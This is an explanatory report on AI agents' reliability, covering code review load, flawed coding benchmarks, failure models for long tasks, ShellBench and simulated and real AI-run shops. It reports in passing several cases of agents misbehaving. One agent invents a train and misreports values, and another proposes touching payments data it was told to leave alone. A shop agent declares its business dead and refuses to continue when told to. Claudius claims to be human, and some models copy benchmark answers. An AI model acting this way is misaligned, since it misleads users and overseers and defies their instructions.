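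Bun's tests also existed before the agents started. They check the program's behaviour from outside and are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they remained valid when the code they test changed. A new feature needs new tests. If the same agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, and the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

A failed attempt would also have done little harm, because Sumner planned to spend a week testing the idea and the Zig version would have stayed in use if it had not worked. His account shows that a port like this is possible, but a single published success does not show how many similar attempts fail.

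### Twice as many pull requests at one company

At most software companies, developers submit new code in pull requests, sets of changes that a colleague reviews before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, just over double. About 90% of the April 2026 pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

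Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a 46% gain. Starting to use AI raises output by about 12%, and accumulated use raises it by about 31% on top of that. The second part is less certain, because productive developers may use the tools more. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

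The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is too small a gain to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

Human reviewers could not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

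The effect on quality is hard to judge. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses faults that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain in two years. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, because it put no limit on spending on AI tools. From July 2025 to April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while output per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7.

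Volunteers who maintain public software face a similar flood of AI-written pull requests, but they can refuse them. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) finds that maintainers closed, without comment or review, most of the pull requests they had marked as "slop". *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a wider dispute over whether human review is now the obstacle to progress or the last point at which anyone is accountable. The software company StrongDM has a rule that its own agents' "code must not be reviewed by humans."

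### Between code and product

Even a merged change may never reach a user. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised the number of commits (small saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (numbered versions offered to users) by 30%.

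The gain shrinks at almost every stage. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. A central number in the model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one ingredient can make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage, the standard formula with equal weights is

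*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *C* is the supply of code, *H* is human work such as review, and *Y* is the output, all starting at 1. The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If *C* doubles and *H* stays the same, output rises by 21%. With an unlimited supply of code, it rises by only 26%. The equal weights are chosen here for illustration, but they show why an agent that writes ten times faster may hardly change how much a team delivers. Somebody still has to decide whether a change is wanted, fit it together with other people's changes and prepare the release.

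Bun's port partly avoided this limit because its tests replaced much of the human review. A company with weaker tests cannot replace human review as easily.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large application marketplaces. The number of new applications rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The new applications may be poor, or people may need time to find them; the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, where an increase in code might be worth more than the count of public releases suggests.

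### Why benchmark scores misstate readiness

Benchmark scores can make agents look closer to working independently than they are. For about two years, AI developers advertised their models' results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem comes from a fault reported in one of 12 public software projects. The model receives the report and the faulty code, and has to write a repair without seeing the tests used to grade it. It passes if the repair fixes the fault and breaks nothing else that the tests check.

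Passing those tests is easier than satisfying the software's maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem.

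That figure already allows for inconsistency among the maintainers. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted in the past, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the models' results by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% counts as 50%. The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to criticism. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR does not present the result as a limit on what agents can do. Acceptance can be higher in ordinary use. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 73.5% of the agent pull requests it studied, all of which reorganised existing code, although many of these introduced new warnings from automated quality checks.

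Benchmarks can also reject good work. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. Another checked for fixes to three faults, though the description covered only one.

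Training, by contrast, raises scores, because the problems come from public code that many developers also use to train models. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only a problem's ID number, the model reproduced details of the problem and its fix. Every model OpenAI tested had seen at least some of the problems.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of the 80.3% score, so at least ten points came from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so thin that an incomplete repair can pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes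 that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories instead of working them out.

Because the errors go in both directions, nobody can turn a benchmark score into the share of a company's repairs that an agent could do alone. A more useful test measures whether a maintainer would accept the work. One such benchmark is FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, for which more than 20 maintainers wrote marking schemes for tasks from their own projects (AI Beat, 2026).

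### Software work that needs only light oversight

Under light oversight, a person sets the goal, watches how the work is going and reads samples of the result. This suits software work whose correct outcome somebody can pin down before the agent starts. Good candidates are ports, upgrades to a new version of a library, repairs of faults that a test can reproduce, and changes that make code faster without altering its output. Even then, several conditions should hold:

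- The tests exist beforehand, cover the behaviour that users rely on, and are out of the agent's reach, so that it cannot weaken them.
- A reviewer that has not seen the author's reasoning, whether a person or another model, looks for faults in each change.
- Someone who knows the code reads samples, looks for stand-ins and skipped tests, and can stop the work.
- The company can try the result on a few users first and go back to the old version.
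- The agent works on a copy, away from live systems, so that it cannot delete a database that customers use.

Bun's port came close to meeting all of these and still introduced 19 known faults. That is tolerable in a developer's toolkit with a trial version, but probably not in software that controls a medical device.

Changes to security, complicated features, or code that does several things at once need closer human review. Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were reluctant to accept such changes without further explanation, even when the automated tests passed, and were more reluctant if AI had written them. Some of that extra reluctance may be prejudice, since the reviewers knew which changes were AI-written. But METR's maintainers did not know this, and they still turned down about half of the repairs that had passed the tests.

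Agents can write much of the code for new features, but a person has to judge whether it does what users need. A company that wants more features from its agents should therefore work out how many hours its reviewers have before it sets a target for output. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

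## Experiments on why long plans fail and results vary

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366). At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore more than doubles the success rate on the whole task, which may be one reason time horizons have grown so fast.

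The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that one mistake ruins the result. The second assumption didn't hold for Bun's port, because the compiler and the tests exposed thousands of mistakes and the agents repaired them. Repairing mistakes can help as much as avoiding them. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and it completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks.

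### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. The probability of success is then

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

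where *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. A task of length *h* succeeds half the time, one of length 2*h* a quarter of the time, and so on.

Setting *S*(*t*) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32*h*. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours, so Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR's figure is 70 minutes. Ord's model also overestimates the 80% horizons of other AI models, though by less. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put them at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts about a third.

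Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, *k*, that lets the risk of failure change during a task. The risk is constant if *k* is 1 and declines if *k* is lower. Hamilton's estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. This might happen if agents mostly fail while working out what a task requires and are unlikely to fail once they have found an approach.

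Ord also warns that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. An employer who needs 99% reliability therefore can't get a usable number from either curve.

### Why unequal tasks flatten the curve

The curve would also flatten if the risk stayed constant during each task but some tasks were much harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks, whatever their length, are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 3 hours, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of 120 hours. The table compares this mixture with a single half-life of 12 hours and with METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6. The first two columns of percentages are illustrative calculations.

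| Time a skilled person needs | Single half-life of 12 hours | Mixture of hard and easy tasks | METR's curve for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 89% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 69% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 44% | 40% |

The mixture is much closer to METR's curve. At 12 hours the agent already fails 94% of the hard tasks, so it has few successes left to lose on them as tasks get longer, and its success rate on the easy ones falls slowly. The mixture's 80% horizon is about 2.1 hours, and a wider spread of difficulty would bring it closer to 70 minutes.

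Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this. A mixture of tasks with constant risks can produce any curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. If the ratio is below a quarter, tasks in which the risk rises or falls as the agent works can also produce the same curve. For Opus 4.6, the ratio is about a tenth. Such a curve therefore can't show whether agents tend to fail early, accumulate errors as they work, or can't do some of the tasks.

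Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs of the same task were unanimous, all successes or all failures. About 60% would be unanimous if runs were independent and the agent had the same chance of success on every task of a given length, so much of the variation probably comes from differences between tasks. Zhao's reanalysis finds some evidence against a constant or falling risk of failure for five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times, and the analysis needs several assumptions that nobody can check with these data. Zhao concludes that researchers need experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

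### Short-sighted first choices

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed as many causes of failure other than planning as they could. Their agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links a film, for example, to its director and its country. Nothing happened by chance, and every graph contained a route to the answer. The researchers changed only how the agent picked its next link, keeping the model and the rest of the scaffold the same.

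They looked particularly at traps, which are links that seem best at the time but lead away from the answer. Suppose the question is which country a film's director was born in. The link from the film to "country" matches a word in the question, but it leads to the country where the film was made.

| How the agent chooses a link | Takes a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovers after the first error |
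|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search: keeps several routes, ranked by immediate scores | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE, the researchers' own method | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

FLARE simulates routes three steps ahead, has a language model compare their outcomes, and uses the comparison to re-rate each route's first step. The agent then takes one step and plans again. Beam search considers more routes than the simplest method but falls into more traps, because it ranks the routes by the same short-sighted scores.

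When the researchers forced a correct first move, all the methods did about equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed. The first choice therefore seems to cause most of the difference between the methods. Looking ahead also helped the agents recover, but even FLARE's agents recovered from fewer than a third of their first errors. In most of the remaining failures, the agents didn't search widely enough or didn't stop at the right time.

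These experiments used old models. The work on traps ran on LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and the strongest model in the accuracy comparisons was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The title's contrast between reasoning and planning also depends on a narrow definition of reasoning, as picking the action that scores best at the current step. Many newer models write out and compare several courses of action before they choose one. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores, FLARE raised success from 61.3% to 77.8%, but a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's search. Agents can apparently learn much of this foresight in training.

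Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that for any agent that looks only at immediate scores, there is an environment where it scores zero and a good planner scores as high as one likes. This worst-case result doesn't show how often such traps occur in ordinary work, which can't be measured on a knowledge graph.

### Where longer tasks break down

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, gradually lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, and collected more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks. They measured a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so that an agent's unnecessary actions would not make the task look longer. For example, finding and buying headphones for less than $200 takes eight actions.

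Success held steady or declined slightly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions on website tasks, and after more on operating-system and database tasks. The robot's success fell steeply with even one or two additions. After the drop, the two models did about equally badly on website, operating-system and database tasks.

A sharp drop in success does not fit well with a constant risk of failure, under which each added part would remove the same proportion of successes. It suggests that the parts of a long task interfere with one another. However, the researchers lengthened some tasks by inserting necessary steps and others by joining independent tasks, and they recommend joining for websites and robots. An agent that completes 60% of single tasks will complete only 36% of pairs and 22% of triples, even if the tasks do not interfere with one another. The early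 failures on websites and with the robot may therefore partly reflect how the researchers built the tasks. METR would not count a string of unrelated jobs as one long task.

The researchers then had a language model sort the failed runs into seven categories. They attribute 72.5% to what happened during the run, which includes poor plans, misread instructions, missed changes in the environment and errors carried forward. The other 27.5% they attribute to the agent's design, meaning limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. Two of their database examples show how differently a long task can go wrong:

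- An agent builds an intermediate table and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses the table, so every total is too high.
- A user tells an agent never to touch the payments data. Much later, the agent proposes deleting an index there, although the instruction is still in its context window.

A larger context window would not help in either case. The categories are less clear-cut than the percentages make them look, because one run can belong to several. When two experts labelled the same 40 failures, their agreement score was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's agreement with one expert was higher, at 0.84, but that is little evidence that another expert would accept its labels.

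### Errors that start early and appear late

In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a failing plan can no longer be saved. In their travel tasks, an agent looks up trains, flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary that must meet all of a user's requirements. They tested the open model Qwen3-235B and four Claude models, up to Opus 4.6.

One of their failed runs concerned a two-day trip from Hangzhou to Shaoxing. It went roughly like this:

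1. The user asked for a train between 6:00 and 7:00, the cheapest hotel with a pool, and a visit to the Keyan Scenic Area, among other things.
2. The agent searched for trains. The search tool cut its list short and returned a single train, G7711 at 16:30.
3. Instead of searching again, the agent invented a train, G7713 at 6:40.
4. The finished itinerary put the traveller at Keyan at 17:35, though it closes at 17:00, and allowed 50 minutes for a visit that takes at least two and a half hours.
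5. The itinerary also left out a museum and gave the train fare as 16 yuan instead of 520. It scored 0.188 out of 1.

Zhang, Popa and colleagues blame the invented train for the ruined first day. Their account doesn't explain how a 6:40 departure led to an evening arrival at Keyan. An evening arrival fits the real 16:30 train better. Correcting the visiting hours alone would not have fixed the plan, because the traveller still had no morning train. After the agent learned which requirements it had missed, it made eight new tool calls, searched for trains again and rebuilt both days. The score rose to 0.875.

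The researchers measured how common this pattern is in two ways. First, an automatic check found that the plan contradicted the search results in 27 of 112 failed runs. In all 27, the agent had retrieved the correct value and first wrote the wrong one while assembling the final plan. Second, they kept the first part of a failed run and let a model continue from there, to find the last point from which it could still succeed. Of the 20 runs they could classify, 14 became unrecoverable partway through, four at the first step and only two at the last.

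They conclude that errors appear late but become irrecoverable early. The evidence is thin. It covers few runs, and individual attempts to locate the point of no return came within one step of the majority verdict only 63% of the time. The two methods may also have found different kinds of failure. For example, a wrong hotel price in an otherwise sound plan is easier to correct than a schedule that depends on a train that doesn't exist.

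The timing of the models' reasoning may explain the late mistakes. Claude models can write out private reasoning before they act, but in these runs they did so only on the first turn. In 99.2% of cases, they wrote none when combining more than 20 search results into the final plan. Tripling the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens brought no consistent gain, since the models used only about 230 on average.

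### Consistency across repeated runs

Even on a task of fixed length, an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers measure this with pass@*k*, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^*k*, the share on which it succeeds every time. In an example from *AM-Bench* (2026), an agent that succeeds twice and fails once on a task scores 100% on pass@3 and 0% on pass^3.

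If an agent has the same probability *p* of success on every task, and its attempts are independent, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* is *p*^*k*. The table compares this agent with one that solves the same tasks on every attempt and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench, a test of everyday computer tasks.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
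|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 62.5% chance on every task | 62.5% | 95% | 24% |
| Always solves 62.5% of tasks and never the rest | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |

Astra lies between the two imaginary agents. It solved about half the tasks every time, never solved another quarter, and solved the rest only some of the time. METR found a similar mixture for GPT-5, a much older model, on different tasks.

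Which measure matters depends on the work. A programmer with good tests can run an agent three times and keep whichever version passes, so pass@3 is the relevant figure. Without a reliable way to identify the good attempt, extra attempts add little. Someone who has an agent answer the same kind of email every morning needs every attempt to succeed, so the relevant figure is pass^*k*, with *k* much larger than three.

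Average scores hide most of this variation because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two runs through the same 278 tasks, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make programs run faster, reports that agents' total scores varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds, while the same agent's reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. A stable total can help a company compare two agents, but staff who use an agent for individual tasks will still see its results vary. Rankings can also mislead when models have similar scores. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that ranking four models from one run per question gave a different order 29.3% of the time.

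### ShellBench

*ShellBench* is the largest of these comparisons and includes several of the strongest models of late 2026. To build it, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 10 million requests from users of personal AI assistants into groups and had developers create 100 tasks from the common ones, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. Each task comes with a folder of realistic clutter, typically 188 files, in which some records are out of date or contradict others. In November 2026 they ran 12 models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model did not run in one scaffold, which left 53,100 runs.

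On average, agents passed 44.4% of attempts. Given three attempts at each task, they succeeded at least once on 61.2% of tasks and all three times on 28.2%. The best three models scored almost the same, with Astra passing 62.5% of attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 61.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%. The weakest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, passed 18.8%.

In ShellBench, the choice of model explained 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of scaffold only 0.4%. This seems to contradict the survey by Chen and colleagues, which found that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold. But the median run took between 1.3 and 2.9 minutes, depending on the scaffold, and a scaffold probably has to do more when a task lasts for hours. Among the five best models, whose abilities are more alike, the scaffold explained 16.5% of the variation, and in Claude Code, GPT-6.1 Sol scored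 about eight points below its average.

A run passes only if it meets every requirement, and many tasks require the agent to name the files it relied on. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant that four people could reach, afford and eat at. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed solely because the agent did not name the right files, though the answer would still have been useful to someone who only wanted a restaurant. When the researchers dropped the requirements about sources and outdated information, Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%. Other failures would have cost the user money. On a task about freight bills, 40.3% of runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Of the runs that met every requirement for correctness, 9.9% still broke a safety requirement.

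Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the scaffolds in the comparison, and GPT-6.1 Sol marked 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own work. Its marks matched people's on 89.9% of 278 sampled decisions. It was too harsh more often than too lenient, since people confirmed only 64 of the 80 failures it had recorded. When it marked the same 40 pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Some of the agents' apparent inconsistency therefore comes from the marking, and the true rate of success on all three attempts is probably somewhat higher than 28.2%.

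### How well the remedies work

Searching ahead, as FLARE does, has good experimental support in small, closed environments. It requires a way to try an action without consequences and judge the result. Software often allows this, because an agent can test several repairs on a copy of the program. An agent negotiating with a supplier can't test several offers this way, because it can't take them back once they are sent.

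Checking progress during the work is a cheaper alternative. With PIVOT, the agent writes a plan, compares its progress with the plan after every three rounds of tool calls, changes its approach when a tool fails, and checks the finished answer against each requirement. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6. The shopping tasks resemble the travel tasks, and GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches and other tools.

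| Tasks | Plain agent | PIVOT, checking its own work | PIVOT, told which requirements it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel (average score) | 86.0 | 89.3 | 96.2 |
| Shopping (tasks solved) | 50.8% | 55.8% | 98.3% |
| GAIA (tasks solved) | 57.0% | 64.8% | 71.5% |

The last column is an upper limit, because the benchmark's marking program supplied the list of missed requirements. On the shopping tasks, the agent could repair almost every failed plan once it was told what was wrong, but it found few of the faults by itself. Exact feedback helped less on GAIA, because the agent often could not find the information it needed.

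The final check contributed most to PIVOT's travel scores. Removing it lowered them by 13.3 points on average across the five models, compared with 4.2 points for removing the periodic comparisons. But with Opus 4.6, removing any one of the final check, the written plan or the rule for changing approach left PIVOT at 76 to 78 points, below the plain agent's 86, so adding some of these steps without the others can apparently lower scores.

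In a worker-critic loop, where one agent does the work and another looks for faults, the critic can also do harm. Zhang, Popa and colleagues found that in an earlier system, SE-Agent, the share of the critic's complaints that were justified fell from 99% to 49% as the underlying model improved. A better worker leaves fewer real faults, but this critic kept complaining. With Opus 4.6, it made 95 unnecessary corrections, 40 of which lowered the score. Chen and colleagues similarly report that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside evidence. The reviewers in Bun's port had the advantage of a compiler and a large set of tests, which could settle many disagreements.

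The evidence for better memory comes mostly from studying why agents fail. Wang, Bai and colleagues recommend memory that reminds the agent of earlier constraints, but they did not test it. In Zhang, Popa and colleagues' travel runs, the most common failure, at 44% to 47% of cases, was that the agent found the right information and ignored it. Storing more information would not fix this, but reminding the agent of it when it writes the plan might. FLARE's memory of earlier simulations cut token use from about 34,000 to 21,000 per question but left accuracy almost unchanged.

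Switching to a better model has sometimes helped more than any of these methods. On the travel tasks, the plain agent scored 62.9 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 86.0 with its successor, Opus 4.6. PIVOT without outside feedback added 13.6 points to the older model's score and 3.3 to the newer one's. The trap and recovery figures from LLaMA 3.1 8B, and the breaking points of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, are therefore better evidence of how plans fail than of how often a current agent's plans fail. More reasoning by the same model helps less reliably. On ShellBench, raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level added 19.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but only 2.9 to 4.2 for the three leading models, and Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell by 4.1.

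## Agents running a small business for months

A typical ShellBench run takes under three minutes, but a shop runs for months, and an order placed in the first week affects how much stock and cash it has in the tenth. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of the start-up Andon Labs, built *Vending-Bench*, a simulated vending machine business, to test whether agents can keep such a business going. They chose this job because every part of it is easy, so an agent that fails has probably lost track of the business rather than met a step that was too hard.

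### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. If it can't pay for ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, emails them, and orders by giving the products, quantities, delivery address and an account to charge. A language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies, using facts about the real companies. The goods reach the agent's storage a few days later. The agent then tells a second agent, which stands in for a person on site, to fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash.

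A formula simulates customer demand. For each product, GPT-4o supplies a usual price, the daily sales at that price, and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. If ten cans of cola sell each day at $2 and the elasticity is −1.5, raising the price by 20% cuts sales by 30%, to seven cans. The program adjusts the result for the weekday, season, weather and range of products, and adds some random noise.

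The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its record, so the agent has a scratchpad and two databases for notes. A run lasts at most 2,000 messages. The score is the agent's net worth, including unsold stock at its purchase price.

Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. One person, who had never seen the task, finished with $844 after five hours. But Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of five runs, and in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. With only one human attempt, we can't tell how much people's results vary, although this person thought going bankrupt was very unlikely.

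### A good run and a collapse

In Sonnet's best run, the agent tracked how many units of each product remained and how fast they sold. It worked out that sales rise at weekends, which the human player had missed. When money was short, it cut an order to 60 cans of Red Bull. But throughout the run it made the expensive mistake of ordering new goods whenever the machine ran low instead of refilling it from storage, so much of its final net worth was unsold stock.

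Sonnet's shortest run covered about 18 simulated days:

1. The agent assumed that an order had arrived before it had, and told its helper to fill the machine. The helper reported errors.
2. The agent misread the bankruptcy rule as ten days without sales, and searched for a support team that did not exist.
3. It announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept coming, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.
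4. Told to carry on, it replied that the business was dead, and in the end it sent empty messages.

The agent still had most of its money and only needed to check the storage again later. Backlund and Petersson traced most of the failures to the same misunderstanding. Suppliers' emails gave an expected delivery date, and agents tried to stock the goods that morning, although the delivery might not arrive until the afternoon. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent then began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages. These runs failed because the agents did not recover from one small error, not because errors accumulated over a long time.

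Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that the agents failed because their context windows filled up. They compared the day on which each model's 30,000-token window filled with the day on which its sales stopped. They argue that if long input were the cause, performance should have fallen while the window was still filling. Sonnet's window was full after 51 days on average, but its sales stopped after 102. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one.

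The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on one unusual model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days and filled its context window after 111 days. Without that model, the correlation is 0.81. Even that would not prove that full windows cause collapse, since a model that does little each day will tend to stop selling and fill its window later. The transcripts are more convincing, because in the 18-day run the window was probably far from full when the agent misread its delivery.

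### The latest scores

The second version of the test lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the additions include suppliers who cheat, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the bank balance at the end, so unsold stock no longer counts. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

The table combines Andon Labs' public leaderboard, *Vending-Bench 2*, with its late September report, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each model's average covers five or six runs.

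| Model | Average balance after a year | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The best agents have also become much steadier. Andon Labs reports Astra's average with a margin of ±$1,074. If even one run in five had ended with the original $500, that margin would be more than three times as wide, whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. Total collapse therefore no longer seems to be the main problem for the leading models, which stay in business all year but make much less than they could.

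### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tested whether AI could run a real shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase an agent called Claudius, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the office messaging service. It could search the web, email suppliers and keep notes. Andon Labs' staff refilled the shelves.

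Claudius lost money. Anthropic credits it with finding suppliers of unusual goods, but concludes that "we would not hire Claudius". When employees asked for tungsten cubes, Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. After one of them pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was on the staff, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it also claimed to be human.

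In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on newer Claude models and gained customer records, better web search and a stock system that showed what each item had cost. It also had to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them, a simple procedure that Anthropic considers one of the most useful changes. Weeks with a loss became rare. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to keep Claudius to its targets, helped less. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

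Claudius could still be fooled after it started making a profit. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee warned it. After a report of shoplifting, it offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* likewise lists the law and manipulation by customers as the remaining obstacles. Because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the shop's recovery. The customers were also unusual, since many were trying to trick the agent and none was likely to sue.

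### Shops with rent and staff

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in offices, with total sales of more than $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Its later experiments are more ambitious and have gone less well. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, opened in April 2026. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna had a budget of $100,000 and that the shop was not yet profitable in September. The lease costs $7,500 a month, so a year's rent equals 90% of that budget.

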